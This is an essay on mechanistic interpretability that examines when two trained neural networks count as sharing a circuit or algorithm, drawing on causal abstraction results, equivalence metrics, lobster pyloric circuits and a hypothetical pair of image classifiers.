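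The result depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. One unit, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

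This circuit fails if we test units directly, because changing D₁ has no effect on the output, whereas changing B₁ in the algorithm reverses the answer. If we may recombine D₁ and D₂ into new variables, "set B₁ to no match" becomes a compound operation that sets D₁ to zero and makes D₂ indicate whether the second pair differs. With that operation allowed, the circuit passes every test. Whether it uses the same algorithm as the first network therefore depends on which translations between algorithm and circuit we permit.

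### The objection from unrestricted maps

Philosophers had already raised this problem about ordinary objects. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if we can map physical states to computational states however we like, almost anything implements almost any program, so that, in Searle's example, a wall runs a word processor. David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also have the right parts, with the right causal relations between them.

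Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal relations alone don't solve the problem for neural networks. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
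- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain how this works. Since every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variables for that input and write them into new coordinates. After the experimenter swaps one of these variables, the map can convert the result back into activations that happen to produce the answer the algorithm predicts, so the experimenter credits the network with computation done by the map.

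The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With flexible nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained network for the matching-pairs task. For name completion, they got near-perfect scores from randomly initialised Pythia models. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. Because a random network can pass this test, a pass isn't evidence that two trained networks share an algorithm.

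The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily read anything stored along a direction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more successful during training, roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map succeeded almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not derive a formal reason to prefer linear maps from it. Some small networks also do store information nonlinearly.

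Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they missed meaningful variables in harder tasks. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three partial remedies: giving each variable a separate group of components, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and intervening on several variables together.

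Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, since the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they think such a map lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to build the map. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names did poorly by this standard, with low accuracy on another set.

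Accepting every contrived implementation makes "same algorithm" nearly useless as a criterion of identity, so a comparison between runs needs the stricter standard. Comparing runs also allows a check that isn't possible with one network. Researchers can choose the kind of map, its size and the training procedure on the first run, then keep those choices fixed for the second and test both on new inputs. They should also apply the same procedure to an untrained network as a control. If the untrained network passes too, the match between the trained runs is not evidence that they learned the same algorithm.

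### Same answers, different methods

The rule that sounds loosest counts two mechanisms as the same if they compute the same function. People assume something close to it whenever they replace one model with another because the two have equal benchmark scores. The rule requires no map and no access to the network's interior, and behaviour is what affects users. Ned Block raised the classic objection in 1981, that a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table could converse as well as a person without thinking.

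In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built a realistic case of this kind. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and the other two look for repeats without sorting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone is little help in distinguishing them.

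Their method compares algorithms without identifying them. For each network, they create variants that should share its algorithm, for instance by altering components that the task doesn't use. They then test whether the network's internal activations are closer, under linear maps, to those of its own variant or those of the other network. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer and 1 if neither tends to be closer. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the other two. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore seems to be a matter of degree, with sorting as a broad type that contains several narrower ones.

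For name completion, models scored an average of 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Sun and Toneva also describe the extremes of such comparisons. If a network is described by its full circuit and only one map is allowed, only networks with identical weights count as the same. If it is described only by its input-output function and every map is allowed, any circuit with the right outputs counts as the same.

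### A rhythm with many possible circuits

The pyloric rhythm in lobsters and crabs is a well-studied example of one behaviour that many sets of parameters can produce. A small group of nerve cells generates the rhythm, which moves muscles of the stomach. A pacemaker fires a burst that inhibits two other types of cell, called LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP rebounds and fires a burst, followed by PY.

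Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths. This gave 20,250,000 circuits, of which 20% fired in the right order. They then required 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range they had recorded in 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

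The survivors still included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the survivors, although the simulations went up to 100. Stricter demands on the output changed little. Prinz and colleagues chose individual circuits and, for each one, kept only the circuits within 10% of it on all 15 measurements. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most synapses still covered their full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a later set of models whose bursts all started and ended in the same order. Seven of the 15 parameters in those models spanned over 94% of their allowed range.

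Simulations can't establish how much real animals differ. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether databases of models are suited to measuring this. Prinz and colleagues also noted that a real circuit must keep working as chemical signals alter its cells, which could rule out many of their solutions. But experiments do find variation. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold differences in many of the parameters that matter for the rhythm.

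Biologists can identify the LP cell in each lobster without measuring its synapses, so they can say that two lobsters have the same unit with different weights. Ordinary artificial networks have no comparable way to identify a unit independently of its weights. The lobster case is also weaker evidence for multiple realisability than the huge number of solutions suggests. By Shapiro's test, two circuits that both work by inhibition and rebound but differ in synapse strength are more like one corkscrew design in two sizes. Circuits that lack one of the synapses entirely are better candidates for different designs.

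Ordinary conditions can hide such differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has measurable features, so many circuits must share a rhythm. In Marder's account, crabs coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but extreme changes that made the rhythm break down revealed how the animals differed. Unusual inputs can also reveal differences between neural networks.

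### Two runs with the same eight curves

Two hypothetical image classifiers, run A and run B, have the same architecture. Run A has eight curve detectors, one every 45°, on channels 1 to 8. Run B detects curves at the same eight orientations on other channels, with two channels for the 90° curve, one for tight curves and one for wide ones. In both runs, the weights into the curve detectors follow the same rotation rule. Both networks classify 90% of ordinary photographs correctly.

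The runs make different errors when we rotate the photographs by a quarter turn. Run A's mug detector accepts a handle at any orientation, but Run B's accepts only handles on the left or right, where they nearly always are in photographs. The rotation moves these handles to the top or bottom, so B misses many mugs that A still recognises, while A makes more mistakes on other objects.

| Standard | Same? | Reason |
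|---|---|---|
| Unit and weights | No | The detectors are on different channels |
| Up to reordering | No | Eight channels can't pair off with nine |
| Feature family with its wiring | Yes, for curves | Coverage and incoming wiring agree |
| Algorithm | Only in outline | The mug detectors use the curves differently |
| Input-output function | No | The answers differ on rotated images |

The fourth verdict depends on how specifically we describe the algorithm. "Find curves, then combine them with other evidence to name the object" describes both runs, but "accept a handle at any orientation" describes only A. We can test for this difference by running each network on an upright mug with its handle on the right, while replacing the curve detectors' activations with those from a mug whose handle points up. A should still classify the object as a mug, while B should not.

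Allowing split units would change the second verdict for the curve detectors if the two 90° channels together do what A's single channel does. The circuits as a whole would still differ, because the weights into the mug detectors differ.

Two networks can be equally accurate without meeting the standard in the last row, which requires the same input-output function. If each network gets 10% of the photographs wrong and they never fail on the same one, they disagree on 20% of them. Requiring identical answers on every possible input is so strict that, in the simple networks Sussmann studied, it determines the weights up to reordering the units and flipping signs. So two runs that fail the other four standards won't necessarily meet this one, even though it is supposed to be the loosest.

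### What depends on the choice

Sharkey and colleagues list several practical aims of this research, including monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms and predicting its behaviour in new situations. These aims require circuits to be the same in different respects.

Each neuron label, probe or edit is made for one set of weights. A probe is a direction v that gives activations x the score v · x, for instance to flag a false statement. If a second run stores the same information in rotated coordinates, its activations are Rx for some rotation R, and the old probe computes v · Rx. The correct direction is now Rv, and for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, its cosine similarity to v typically has a magnitude of only about 0.04. The probe still returns scores, so a user may not notice that they are now meaningless. If we know R, we can replace v with Rv and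 recover the original scores, because Rv · Rx = v · x. McCann's results on small language models suggest that such a rotation can sometimes work well enough to reuse an autoencoder. Without a suitable rotation, someone has to train a new probe.

The same applies to an edit. Suppose an engineer stops an error by setting the weight from channel 12 to channel 30 to zero. After retraining, that weight may have nothing to do with the error. The procedure that located the weight may still work, which makes it more useful to publish than the channel numbers. Attention heads can also change roles as a single network trains further, so a label should name the checkpoint as well as the model.

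A claim about a family can be tested on the next run without carrying anything over from earlier runs. For example, "Networks of this design, trained on these photographs, have curve detectors with no gap wider than 50°" is false if any run has a wider gap. A claim about an algorithm can also predict errors, such as which mugs run B misses. Neither kind of claim identifies the channel an engineer should edit.

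### Does "it depends" avoid the question?

These examples suggest that the right level depends on the claim. A sceptic could call this an evasion, because researchers who can choose the level can declare almost any two runs the same or different, much as they can find any algorithm in any network by using an unrestricted map.

However, the claim being made limits the choice of level, and we can identify that level by asking which changes to the network would leave the claim true. Renumbering the units makes "channel 379 detects this curve" false, so that claim concerns a unit. Renumbering doesn't affect "removing the curve detectors makes wheels harder to recognise", but giving the wheel detectors other inputs could make it false, so it concerns a family of units and its outgoing wiring. "This model fails on long nested lists because it averages brackets" stays true after both changes, as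 long as the model still averages. Because the claim fixes the level, the next run can refute it.

"The same book" can mean the same novel or the same edition. Two people with different editions of *Emma* have read the same novel, but a note about a misprint on page 40 may apply to only one of their copies. So there need not be a single correct answer to whether they have the same book.

Once we know which units, wiring, intermediate variables and errors two runs share, there is no further fact about whether the old mechanism came back. Derek Parfit made a similar point about identity in 1984, using the example of a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If we know all of this, we can still ask whether it is the same club, but the answer would tell us nothing more about what happened.

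The charge is fair against researchers who pick the level of comparison after seeing the results. With the invented runs, they could report the eight shared orientations if they hope for universal features, or the nine mismatched channels if they doubt them. Either report would be accurate, but the researchers wouldn't have tested a claim. They should state the claim, the permitted maps and the threshold before they compare the runs.

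The charge also holds when someone uses evidence at one level to support a claim at another. Suppose a developer reports that retraining has removed a model's ability to identify people from photographs, because the units that used to do it no longer respond to faces. That evidence covers only those units, and other parts of the network might still be able to do the job. Supporting the developer's claim would take a search for other units, families and algorithms, along with tests of whether the model can still identify anyone.
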